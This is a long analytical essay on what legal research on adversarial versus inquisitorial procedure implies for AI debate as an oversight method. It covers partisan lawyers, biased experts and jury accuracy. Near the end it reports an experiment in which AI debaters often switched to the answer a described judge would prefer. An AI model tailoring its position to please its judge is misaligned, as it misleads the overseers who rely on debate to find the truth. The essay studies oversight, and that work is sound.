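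The 104 students, all in their first year, played the attorneys and had five chances to buy facts about the fight. Each additional fact cost more than the last, much as a lawyer's later discoveries take more work, and the students believed that unspent points would raise their pay. Half of them were partisans, who would earn more if their client won. The other half had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The researchers also controlled what share of the facts favoured each student's side. Averaged over the two kinds of opponent that students believed they faced, the number of facts they bought was:

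| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Partisan students | Neutral students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the evidence was going against them. Lind and colleagues suggest that a neutral student stops looking once she feels sure of what happened, while a partisan stops once he has enough to win, so a partisan who is losing has to keep looking.

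The extra searching did not give the judge more facts overall. Pairs of partisans presented about 18 or 19 different facts between them and pairs of neutral students about 20, with no reliable difference. Lind and colleagues contrasted this with the common claim among American lawyers that partisan investigation is the most likely way to bring out all the relevant facts. The result does not support that claim, though it comes from one experiment with students and a ready-made stock of facts.

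### What the judge ends up seeing

The contest changed the balance of the evidence. Partisan students held back almost everything that hurt their clients, while neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students and worked out what a judge, had there been one, would have received from each pair.

When the facts were evenly split, two partisans presented them that way. When 25% of the facts favoured one side and 75% the other, two partisans shifted the split to about 36% and 64%, because the side with the weaker case had searched longer and had more facts to present. Two neutral students left it at 25% and 75%. Pairing one partisan with one neutral student always helped the partisan's client, for example by turning an even split into 60–40. Lind and colleagues compare this arrangement to German criminal courts, where the defence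 lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is less so.

The adversarial pairs tilted the evidence towards the underdog. Whether that is a fault depends on why the evidence looked lopsided. If the early facts were an unlucky sample, the underdog's extra work corrects for it, but if they were representative, it makes a weak case look stronger than it is. In the second case, a judge who only counts the facts on each side would still pick the right side at 36–64. But a reviewer who needs to know how strong the evidence is, for instance whether a safety claim is nearly certain or merely likely, would get the wrong impression.

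People in disputes seem to notice which side a procedure benefits. *Procedure*, a 1976 article by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues from the same research programme, describes an earlier study in which some participants knew that the evidence favoured them and others knew that it didn't. Everyone liked the adversarial procedure best, but those with strong evidence liked inquisitorial procedure more than those with weak evidence did. Participants who didn't yet know which side they would be on preferred procedures they believed would favour the disadvantaged party. That preference reflects a reasonable view of fairness, but it has little to do with accuracy.

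In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) use an economic model to give a more hopeful account of what a judge can learn from two one-sided presentations. The jury in their model is naive, because it treats the evidence as a random sample when each side has shown only what helps it, and biased by beliefs it held before the trial. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, provided both sides choose to produce evidence.

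The trick is that favourable evidence is cheaper to find for the side that is right. Suppose 70% of all possible tests on the steel would favour the town, and every test costs *c*. The town must pay for 1/0.7 tests, on average, to get one favourable result, and the firm must pay for 1/0.3. Let *h* be the number of favourable results the town shows and *t* the number the firm shows, and suppose the jury rates the town's case at *h*/(*h* + *t*). One more result gains the town roughly *t*/(*h* + *t*)² and gains the firm roughly *h*/(*h* + *t*)². Each side keeps testing until the gain no longer covers the cost:

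*t*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/0.7 and *h*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/0.3

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *h*/*t* = 7/3, so the jury correctly rates the town's case at 70%. If the jury starts out favouring the firm, the town gains more from each extra result and the firm gains less, and the change in their efforts cancels the bias.

This simplified version works only if both sides have the same testing costs and the same amount at stake. If tests cost the firm half as much as they cost the town, the jury's estimate moves towards the firm, and no one could tell why from the evidence. The cost of a favourable result must also reflect the truth. That condition fails in the example of A's five missing documents, which A's advocate couldn't obtain at any price.

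Later models by some of the same economists are less favourable to the adversarial side. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party with an inquisitorial court that uses the average of a neutral sample. The parties are better informed, but the inquisitor is impartial, and neither system is better in general. For example, if test readings are spread evenly over a range, the midpoint between the highest and lowest is a very good estimate of the centre. If a few readings are far from the rest, the average is a better guide.

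Sometimes the parties agree on the evidence but disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that judges imperfectly which of two interpretations is more likely, with each side choosing the interpretation it presents. A more extreme interpretation wins less often but brings a larger gain if it wins. In the model, the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This is another advantage for the underdog, and it doesn't come from extra searching. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing the interpretations, or as the amount of evidence grows. The overseers who need debate most are poor at comparing interpretations, so they would depend on having plenty of evidence to remove the bias.

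### The price of two searches

If a case involves ten documents, a neutral clerk could present them all once. In an adversarial hearing, two people are paid to go through them, and each has an interest in making the other's documents look bad. The economist Gordon Tullock criticised adversarial systems in works of 1975 and 1980. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) summarises his complaint: such systems spend too much because they needlessly duplicate effort and produce too much misleading information.

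Emons and Fluet built a model to weigh that expense against accuracy. In the model, an arbiter sets the damages one party owes another. Both parties know the true amount, but the arbiter knows only the average amount in such cases and how widely amounts vary. Emons and Fluet first assume that testimony is always truthful but costs something to give.

Suppose the average award is £100,000 and testifying costs £10,000. Under adversarial procedure, the plaintiff testifies only if the true amount is at least £110,000, and the defendant only if it is £90,000 or less. In between, neither side testifies and the arbiter awards £100,000, which is wrong by less than £10,000 and saves the cost of testimony. The two never both testify, because one truthful statement settles the matter. Under inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter must decide whether to order testimony before knowing if it will make much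 difference. The expected loss is then the smaller of γ, the cost of always ordering testimony, and θσ², the loss from mistakes made without it, where σ² is the variance of the true amounts and θ is the weight society puts on accuracy.

Adversarial procedure does better than inquisitorial procedure when accuracy matters moderately, because the parties speak up only when the usual award would be badly wrong. Inquisitorial procedure does better when accuracy matters very little, or when it matters so much that the arbiter orders testimony every time and tolerates no error.

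Emons and Fluet then let the parties exaggerate, at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration, as when an expert witness charges more for a bigger distortion. The arbiter corrects for this, so the party who testifies spends money on an exaggeration that misleads nobody. An inquisitorial arbiter can order both parties to testify, and each then exaggerates less because the arbiter gives each statement less weight. If exaggeration is expensive and appearing to testify is cheap, inquisitorial procedure does better however much accuracy matters.

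That supports Tullock, but not all economists agree with him about cost. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that any given level of justice costs society less under adversarial procedure. They still think inquisitorial procedure may be better overall, because the state controls what investigators spend, while spending in an adversarial case depends mainly on how rich the parties are.

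Tullock's objection about money is weaker for AI debate, which is cheap to run, but misleading material is more of a worry. Emons and Fluet's arbiter knows exactly how much to discount each claim, whereas a lay judge facing AI debaters may have no idea. Human judges also have limited attention, and seeing through a debater's exaggeration uses some of it.

### Does a contest keep the judge's mind open?

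Fuller defended argument between opposing sides as the remedy for judges who make up their minds too soon. In 1972 Thibaut, Walker and Lind published a direct test of this idea, using a tavern fight much like the one in the evidence-buying study. College students acted as judges and heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and half that he hadn't. The researchers had led some judges to expect a guilty defendant. In the adversarial version, one person at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging facts and another at a table marked "defense" read the helpful ones. In the other version, a single person read both sets.

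Judges without the planted expectation decided much the same way in both versions. Judges with that expectation found the defendant guilty significantly more often when they heard all the facts from one person. The gap was widest partway through, when those judges had heard only the facts against him.

Crombag reports that Thibaut and Walker claimed in 1975 that adversarial procedure is better at both establishing the facts and combating bias. In an article from the same year, *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaska accepted the findings of the 1972 experiment but argued that they meant much less than they seemed to.

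Damaska's main complaint was that neither version was inquisitorial, because the judges did no investigating. In both versions, they were given facts already sorted into two sets. They heard fifty statements instead of evidence, and used these to judge whether the stabbing was lawful. As far as he could tell, they were supposed to accept the statements as true. He thought this was more like hearing the lawyers' closing speeches than hearing witnesses.

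The researchers also had no independent way to tell whether the defendant had acted lawfully, so the judges who followed their bias may have reached the correct verdict. A procedure that makes judges slower to convict will reduce false convictions, but it could increase the total number of mistakes. Damaska added that the facts were evenly balanced, with twenty-five on each side, so a small influence could decide the result.

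In his view, the experiment supported only the narrow conclusion that, in close cases, two people summing up agreed facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one person does. That is a fair reading. For AI oversight, it still suggests that an overseer who already expects a particular answer should hear the two sides from separate advocates, even if a neutral investigator gathered the facts.

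Damaska shared Fuller's worry that an inquisitorial judge may settle on a theory too early. But he also described a problem that the economic models leave out by assuming that nobody can fake evidence. A lawyer who prepares a witness before trial has a one-sided view of the case, and the witness may fill gaps in her memory with details that seem to fit that view, then sincerely remember them as things she saw. This can change testimony even when both sides behave ethically. He guessed that courts under continental procedure probably receive somewhat more information overall, but acknowledged that it might be less reliable.

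Damaska also proposed a better experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a death caused by a drunk driver, and list every fact a viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would act as witnesses, perhaps with one planted liar. Some judges would question the witnesses themselves, while others would watch two lawyers examine and cross-examine them. Half the judges in each group would start with a bias. The researchers could then check each judge's account against the film. The AI debate experiments also let researchers check judges' answers, because they use questions with known answers.

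### Private and correlated information

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek came closer to comparing the two systems in an experiment, published in 2000, on how well each brings out hidden facts. Inquisitorial procedure did better with private information, where one side knew the hidden fact and the other had nothing to go on, but adversarial procedure did better with correlated information, where what the other side knew gave it some clue.

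This fits the example of the ten documents. A's advocate can't ask for the five documents in B's files if he has no idea that they exist, so he helps the judge no more than the judge's own questions would. If he has seen a letter that refers to one of them, he knows what to ask for, and his partisan motivation becomes valuable to the judge because it gives him a strong reason to keep asking.

When two copies of the same AI model debate the same material, their information is about as correlated as two opponents' information can be. Each has a good idea of what the other knows and where the other's argument is weak. An outside reviewer facing a developer that holds all the test results would be much closer to the case of private information. Evidence that debate works between two copies of a model therefore doesn't automatically apply to a regulatory hearing, even if the procedures look similar.

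Thibaut and Walker came to think that the right procedure depends on the kind of dispute. *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) separates disputes about what is true from conflicts of interest, where the aim is a just division between the parties. For conflicts of interest, they favoured the arrangement used in adversarial courts, in which the parties control the presentation of evidence and a third party decides. For disputes about truth, they preferred to let a disinterested third party control both the evidence and the decision.

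The researchers best known for defending adversarial procedure with experiments did not recommend it for finding the truth. Most questions in AI oversight, such as whether a piece of code is safe, are about truth, and under their theory a neutral investigator should handle them. The theory assumes that there is a disinterested investigator who can understand the answer. When the only experts available are a company with a product to sell, or AI systems whose honesty is in doubt, a question about truth also involves a conflict of interest.

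## What happens when the advocates are unequal or partisan

Few real disputes are as evenly matched as the simplified one in the previous section, where a test cost the town and the firm the same. One side may have a better lawyer, or the lawyers may be equally good but only one side has money for experts. Even well-matched advocates can mislead a judge if taking a side changes what they believe about the facts or what their witnesses remember.

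### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

A lawyer's win rate is a poor measure of her skill, because lawyers and clients choose each other. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by using the way Philadelphia courts assigned lawyers in murder cases. About 95% of people charged with murder there can't afford a lawyer. From April 1993, a clerk assigned every fifth such defendant to the public defenders, who are salaried defence lawyers, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. On average, the two groups should have been equally guilty and faced equally strong evidence.

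The study covered 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Many changed lawyers after the clerk's assignment, for instance because the public defenders had once represented a witness in the case. By a later hearing, only 59% of the defendants assigned to the public defenders still had them, while 15.5% of the other defendants had switched to them. Comparing defendants by their eventual lawyer would bring back the original problem, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by the clerk's assignment and scaled up the difference to account for the switches.

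Life sentences show how the scaling works. Of the defendants assigned to appointed lawyers, 26.2% received one, against 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. But the clerk's assignment made only a 44-point difference to the chance of having a public defender, so the estimated effect of actually having one is 6.7 divided by 0.44, or about 15 points. With adjustments for the charges, the defendant's record and similar factors, the estimates were:

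| Outcome | Defendants assigned appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 4 points lower (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher |

In relative terms, a public defender cut the murder conviction rate by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The figure for murder convictions is the least reliable. It is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and without the adjustments it is only 5 points. The effect on life sentences is much more robust, and it also appears when co-defendants in the same case have different kinds of lawyer.

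If outcomes depended only on the facts, the kind of lawyer wouldn't affect them. It did, so at least one group of clients must have been getting the wrong outcome too often, but the study can't show which. Appointed lawyers may have let their clients receive sentences they didn't deserve, or public defenders may have won undeserved leniency for theirs.

Much of the difference may also have arisen before any trial. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which spared them a murder conviction and a possible life sentence. The study is therefore good evidence that lawyers affect outcomes, but weaker evidence about what happens when unequal advocates argue in front of a judge.

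### Skill and money

The appointed lawyers received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial and for the first half-day in court. After that they earned up to $400 a day, so five full days of trial could pay as much as all the preparation. In federal death penalty trials, lawyers spent an average of 1,889 hours per case. Two appointed lawyers in Philadelphia who spent that many hours between them would have earned just over $2 an hour.

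Public defenders worked in pairs with investigators, and had a limited budget of their own for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer had to ask a judge for the money. The judges also chose which lawyers to appoint, and the fees came out of the courts' own budget, so a lawyer who asked for several experts and filed a lot of motions might worry about getting the next case. Some of the judges and lawyers whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed described this pressure, though at least one appointed lawyer denied that it affected anyone's work. (Anderson had spent eight years in another unit of the public defenders' organisation, which is a reason to rely more on the numbers than on the interviews.)

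Comparing lawyers who work in the same office under the same conditions helps separate the effect of skill from that of money. Anderson and Heaton cite a study by David Abrams and Albert Yoon, who used the random assignment of cases to public defenders in Clark County, Nevada. Each extra year of a lawyer's experience shortened sentences by about 1.7%. The average sentences of the two kinds of lawyer in Philadelphia differed by 31%, which at that rate is equivalent to more than 18 years of experience. Experience is a crude measure of skill, and the Nevada cases were far less serious, but the comparison suggests that pay, preparation time and independence from the judge contributed more to the Philadelphia gap than talent did.

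All these defendants faced publicly funded prosecutors. An underpaid defence lawyer widens the gap between prosecution and defence that Keith Findley complains about, and giving the defence access to the evidence may not be enough to close it. In four Texas counties, prosecutors shared evidence through digital platforms that recorded who had opened it. According to a summary in National Affairs, a study of felony cases there from 2018 to 2020 found that a substantial number of defence lawyers never opened the evidence. These lawyers had access to the files, unlike A's advocate in the previous section's example, who lost because five documents were in B's files.

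### How a role changes the advocate

Lawyers have to argue for one side, but they also need to know how strong their case is, for example when they advise a client to settle. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested whether law students could do both. In groups of three, students held a mock Supreme Court argument about a real insider trading case. They were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the trader or play the judge. Each student then anonymously predicted which side would win the real case.

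More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the trader. The students who played judges were in between. The two groups of advocates can't both have been right. Most of them had known which side they were on for 40 minutes or less. In some classes, half the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

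Other experiments support this. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) put people in opposing roles with very little build-up. Participants viewed their own side favourably and assumed that their opponents were distorting things in the opposite direction. That assumption gives an advocate an excuse to dismiss an opponent's honest criticism. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of adversarial procedure, argues that playing such a role skews people's reading of the evidence, their judgements, their motivations and their emotions. Spamann notes that the bias outlasts the role, which suggests that people aren't just saying what helps them win.

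In a bargaining experiment that Spamann describes, participants played the parties to a dispute, and the bias disappeared when they had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. This is more demanding than a reminder to be neutral. A review of an AI system could easily include a similar step, requiring the developer to submit the best case against its own safety claim before the hearing.

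Much of this would probably not have troubled Fuller. He wanted advocates to be partisan so that the judge could stay neutral, and an advocate who believes in her case may well work harder on it. The bias does more damage when it affects people the judge relies on for facts.

### Experts and witnesses

A court expects the metallurgist in the bridge case to give the same reading of the welds no matter which side pays her. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, published in 2013 by the psychologists Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues, tested this expectation in an experiment. Earlier studies had found that experts in real cases tended to favor the side that hired them, but lawyers might have been choosing experts who already agreed with them.

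The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes a study in which 108 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed the same four sex offenders from the same files. The researchers had offered them a two-day training workshop in return for some paid consulting work. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence.

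Each expert used two scoring systems. The gap was much larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which relies on clinical judgement, than on the other system, which estimates the risk of reoffending from more standardised factors. Hired experts therefore seem safer to rely on when they have less room for interpretation. Counting how often an AI system fails a fixed test leaves less room than reading its transcripts and deciding whether it was being deceptive.

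A judge who hears a biased expert from each side could try to split the difference. That works if both experts are biased by the same amount, but the judge has no way to know whether they are.

The bias can affect which evidence an expert emphasizes even when it doesn't significantly change their conclusion. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each was told to imagine being hired by the defence, by the alleged victim's lawyer or by the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but those assigned to the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those assigned to the alleged victim's lawyer. Half the participants also used a method from intelligence analysis,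 filling in a grid that compared every piece of evidence with every possible explanation, but this made no significant difference.

Otzipka and Volbert had fewer participants than the 206 or more they had planned for, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also report that other researchers tried to create this bias with letters from the two sides and succeeded in one set of experiments but failed in another. There is good evidence that experts favour the side that hires them, but the size of the bias seems to vary a lot with the task.

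Damaska worried that a partisan lawyer could change what an honest witness remembers, and in 1980 researchers published two experiments much like the one he had proposed. In each experiment, about fifty students watched a film of a fight. Other students, playing partisan or neutral lawyers, then interviewed them, and the witnesses testified a week after watching the film. Witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to shift their testimony in favour of that lawyer's client. The shift also influenced people who had not seen the film and had to decide what had happened.

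The lawyer's personality mattered too. Lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, roughly the willingness to manipulate people, often drew out testimony that hurt their own clients. Real trials may have safeguards that these simulations lacked, but real lawyers also have more practice than students at getting useful answers from witnesses.

Leading questions don't change a text or a picture, so AI debaters that quote from fixed material avoid this problem. The problem could return if debaters were allowed to present another AI system's answers as evidence, since the wording of a question can change the answer.

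### Assigned and sincere opponents

If nobody outside the company making a safety claim has a reason to challenge it, whoever runs the review will have to assign someone to do so, as the judges in Philadelphia appointed defence lawyers.

Psychologists who study group decisions call an assigned critic a devil's advocate. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed with their group, and found that the sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas. These results suggest that an assigned critic is better than none but less useful than a sincere dissenter.

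The difference may be smaller in a courtroom. People in a group discussion can dismiss criticism from a colleague who they know is only playing a role, but a judge has to answer both lawyers' arguments despite knowing that they are playing roles. Human advocates assigned to a side also may not stay insincere for long, since many of Spamann's students seem to have half persuaded themselves within the hour.

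Philadelphia's appointed defense lawyers had a duty to resist the prosecution, but some had little reason to do so energetically. AI oversight would risk the same result if reviewers were paid a fixed fee and the company or an overworked regulator chose who got the next contract.

### When one model argues both sides

Michael and colleagues address the problem of unequal lawyers by having one model argue both sides. A developer can give the two copies the same documents, computing budget and number of words, which no court could do for two law firms.

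The answer works only when one party controls both debaters. If a company and an outside reviewer each bring their own AI system, the richer side can buy more computing power and more attempts. Cheap AI won't necessarily help the poorer side catch up. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that when legal work gets cheaper, opponents do more of it to get the same result. For example, digital documents could have made searching for evidence cheaper, but litigators used the large volume of documents to drive up their opponents' costs.

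Even when the debaters are identical, one may have an easier position to defend. Debate depends on this inequality, because the hope is that whoever defends the false answer starts at a disadvantage. But a position can also be easier to defend for reasons unrelated to its truth. The judge may already agree with it, or it may be the position that the model itself holds.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked into the second possibility in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left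 145.

The models then debated each other in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. In the main format, both debaters wrote each turn without seeing the other's. Every pair debated every question twice, swapping positions, and the judge read each debate in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question. Carro and colleagues converted the results into chess-style ratings, in which a higher number means a better chance of winning. o3 came first with +110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 second with +12.9, while the other two were below zero. All four had higher ratings when they defended the answer they believed.

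Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but two of their other results make that interpretation doubtful.

In this format, the judge chose the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever debater defended it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own beliefs played a large part. The judge and the debaters may often have had the same beliefs, which is plausible for chatbots trained in similar ways. If so, a debater defending what it believed would usually be defending the judge's belief too, and would win more often even if believing its answer did not improve its arguments.

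Carro and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. So the debaters won less often with the arguments that GPT-5-chat rated more highly. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate argument, as lying does for people, but are unsure whether this applies to AI. An agreeable judge would explain the pattern at least as well.

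The experiment can't show whether debate led the judge to the truth, since the questions had no agreed answers. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge was not much weaker than the debaters, and that repeating a question is a fairly weak way to measure a model's beliefs.

Speaking order also gave some debaters an advantage. In a second format, one model replied after reading the other's turn, so it always had the last word. The second speaker won far more often than chance would predict in five of the six pairings. This is easy to fix by having both sides write at once or by running each debate twice with the order reversed.

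If two copies of a model can choose their own positions, as in the 2018 proposal, both might defend the answer the judge prefers, and neither would challenge it. Before some of their debates, Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, then asked which answer it would like to defend. The models often switched to the answer that such a judge would prefer, but they rarely switched without the description.

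Using two copies of the same model makes the debaters equally skilled, but this safeguard is weakest when the model is sincerely wrong. Suppose a model mistakenly believes that bad welds brought down a footbridge, when the real cause was the ground beneath it. A developer assigns one copy to blame the welds and another to blame the ground. The first copy argues for what the model believes, while the second has to argue for the truth without believing it. If models argue more persuasively for what they believe, debate would favour the wrong answer when the overseer most needs help. A different model with different beliefs might make a better opponent, even if the two were somewhat unequal in skill.

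Developers can cancel out differences between debaters by making them swap sides, and the effect of speaking order by reversing it. But they can't cancel out a position's advantages this way, because those include its truth and may include the judge's prejudice. A position's win rate reflects both, and developers can measure how much each contributes only by using questions with known answers.

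## Whether lay judges can tell which side is right

A fair contest between well-matched advocates fails if the judge picks the wrong side. Courts rarely find out when this happens. The town and the firm needed a trial because no one had a reliable way to tell whether the firm's welds brought down the footbridge, and the verdict is hard to check for the same reason.

One way to assess juries is to ask the judge presiding over each trial how she would have decided it, and count how often she and the jury agree. Researchers can do this for thousands of ordinary cases, though a judge and jury who agree may both be wrong. Counting convicts whom courts later clear identifies verdicts that were almost certainly wrong, but only in cases that someone reopened. In mock trials, psychologists write the case themselves, plant a flaw in an expert's study and see whether jurors notice it. This gives the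 researchers a known right answer, but the jurors are aware that nobody's liberty or money depends on their decision. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* also lists interviews with jurors and observation of real deliberations, which can show how jurors reason but not whether they are right.

What people say outside a trial can be a poor guide to what they do in one. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, mention a survey in which 106 judges took "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean a probability of 89%, while 25 jurors put it at 79%. That lower threshold should lead juries to convict more readily than judges, but in real trials they convict less readily.

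### How often judges and juries agree

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges across the United States how they would have decided the cases their juries were hearing. They published the results in *The American Jury* (1966), still the best-known study of its kind. Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of it with 318 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They asked judges for their own verdicts before the jury returned. Both studies split the hung juries, those that couldn't reach a verdict, evenly between convictions and acquittals.

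| | Kalven and Zeisel (3,576 trials) | Eisenberg and colleagues (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury would convict | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The totals are close for studies almost fifty years apart, but agreement varied widely by place. In the later study, judges and juries agreed in 89% of the Phoenix trials and only 64% of those in Washington. Kalven and Zeisel also looked at personal injury cases. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, judge and jury agreed in 79% of these, and juries were no more inclined than judges to favour the person suing.

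Judges and juries in criminal cases seem to disagree mostly about how much proof is enough. When judges in the later study rated the evidence as middling, they would have convicted 35 defendants whom the jury acquitted, and acquitted only 10 whom the jury convicted. Kalven and Zeisel thought that a close case also "liberated" jurors to follow their own values instead of the strict law. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) revisits this idea. A jury that acquits because it dislikes the law may still have understood the evidence.

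Kalven and Zeisel concluded that juries generally understood the evidence, and the later figures mostly support them. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the cases the judge considered simple and 81% of those the judge considered moderately complex, but in only seven of the 13 considered highly complex. Thirteen cases are far too few to establish a trend, but the highly complex cases are the ones that most resemble the work of an AI overseer. The good record of juries comes mainly from trials whose evidence the judge thought was easy to follow.

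### From agreement to accuracy

Chance would produce much of the roughly 75% agreement between judges and juries, because both convicted most defendants. Leaving out hung juries, they agreed in 77% of the later trials and 80% of the earlier ones. If they had convicted at the same rates but ignored the evidence, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, worked out what agreement implies about accuracy without treating the judge's verdict as the right answer. Suppose the judge and the jury each have a probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement, *a*, is

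*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving this for *p* gives

*p* = ½(1 + √(2*a* − 1))

With an agreement rate *a* of 77%, the equation gives a jury accuracy of about 87%. The older figures give 89%. The equation also has a second, lower solution, because a judge and jury who were each right only 13% of the time would agree just as often. Spencer uses the higher solution, knowing that it may overstate the jury's accuracy.

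The 87% is best treated as an upper limit on the jury's accuracy. Judge and jury watch the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool both, and their agreement on the wrong verdict is then mistaken for accuracy. If shared mistakes and other shared influences account for 11.5 percentage points of the agreement, the estimate of the jury's accuracy drops to 78%. The upper limit also depends on the assumption that judges are at least as accurate as juries, which Spencer considers plausible because judges have more experience and sometimes know of evidence that the jury never saw.

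A second method used the ratings that judges and jurors gave to the strength of the evidence. Spencer fitted a statistical model in which every defendant has a true status, guilty or not, that nobody observes directly. In the simpler of the two models that fitted well, juries were right about 83% of the time and judges about 88%, a difference small enough to be chance. For every 100 defendants, the estimates come to roughly:

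- 28 who were not guilty, of whom the jury convicted 7;
- 72 who were guilty, of whom the jury acquitted 10.

About one convicted defendant in ten was therefore not guilty. Judges would have acquitted fewer guilty defendants, but probably also convicted more innocent ones.

These numbers depend heavily on the model, which doesn't account for evidence that is strong but misleading. The model may also classify some defendants as "not guilty" because the case against them was weak, regardless of what they did. Spencer warns against applying the results to trials outside the study, since the researchers picked some of the courts because of concerns about hung juries.

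### Wrongful death sentences

Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied death sentences, which people do re-examine for mistakes. Prisoners on death row nearly always keep a lawyer, and courts review almost all of their cases repeatedly. By contrast, about 95% of American felony convictions rest on guilty pleas, which hardly anyone revisits.

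Of the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of that period. The true error rate must be higher, because some prisoners had only just arrived on death row and many others had left it when a court reduced their sentence to life in prison, after which interest in their cases faded. Prisoners no longer facing execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those who still faced it.

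Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a trial, can correct for this. Suppose 1,000 people start on death row and courts exonerate 10 of them in the first ten years. Half of the remaining 990 then have their sentences reduced, which leaves 495. Over the next ten years, courts exonerate 5 of those. A simple count gives 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. But in each decade courts exonerate about 1% of the people still under threat of execution, so someone who stays under threat for both decades has about a 2% chance of exoneration.

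The method gave 4.1% after 21.4 years when applied to the real figures, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. Gross and colleagues think this is, if anything, too low. Courts and governors tend to spare prisoners whose guilt they doubt, so innocent people are probably overrepresented among the prisoners who left death row and whose cases lawyers then stopped pursuing. But a few exonerated prisoners may have been guilty. If a tenth of those exonerated were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%.

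The figure doesn't apply to other crimes, and it leaves out guilty people whom juries acquitted. It also doesn't explain why the juries went wrong. Some may have misjudged the evidence, while others may have drawn a sensible conclusion from a false confession or a mistaken eyewitness. All the trials were adversarial, so neither Gross's estimate nor Spencer's can show whether another procedure would have done better.

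### Judging an expert by her credentials

Jurors can judge an eyewitness by drawing on a lifetime of deciding whom to believe, but that experience helps much less when the witness is an expert, such as a biochemist. Expert testimony is also common. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 civil trials, 86% of which included expert testimony. Well over half of those had opposing experts from the same general field.

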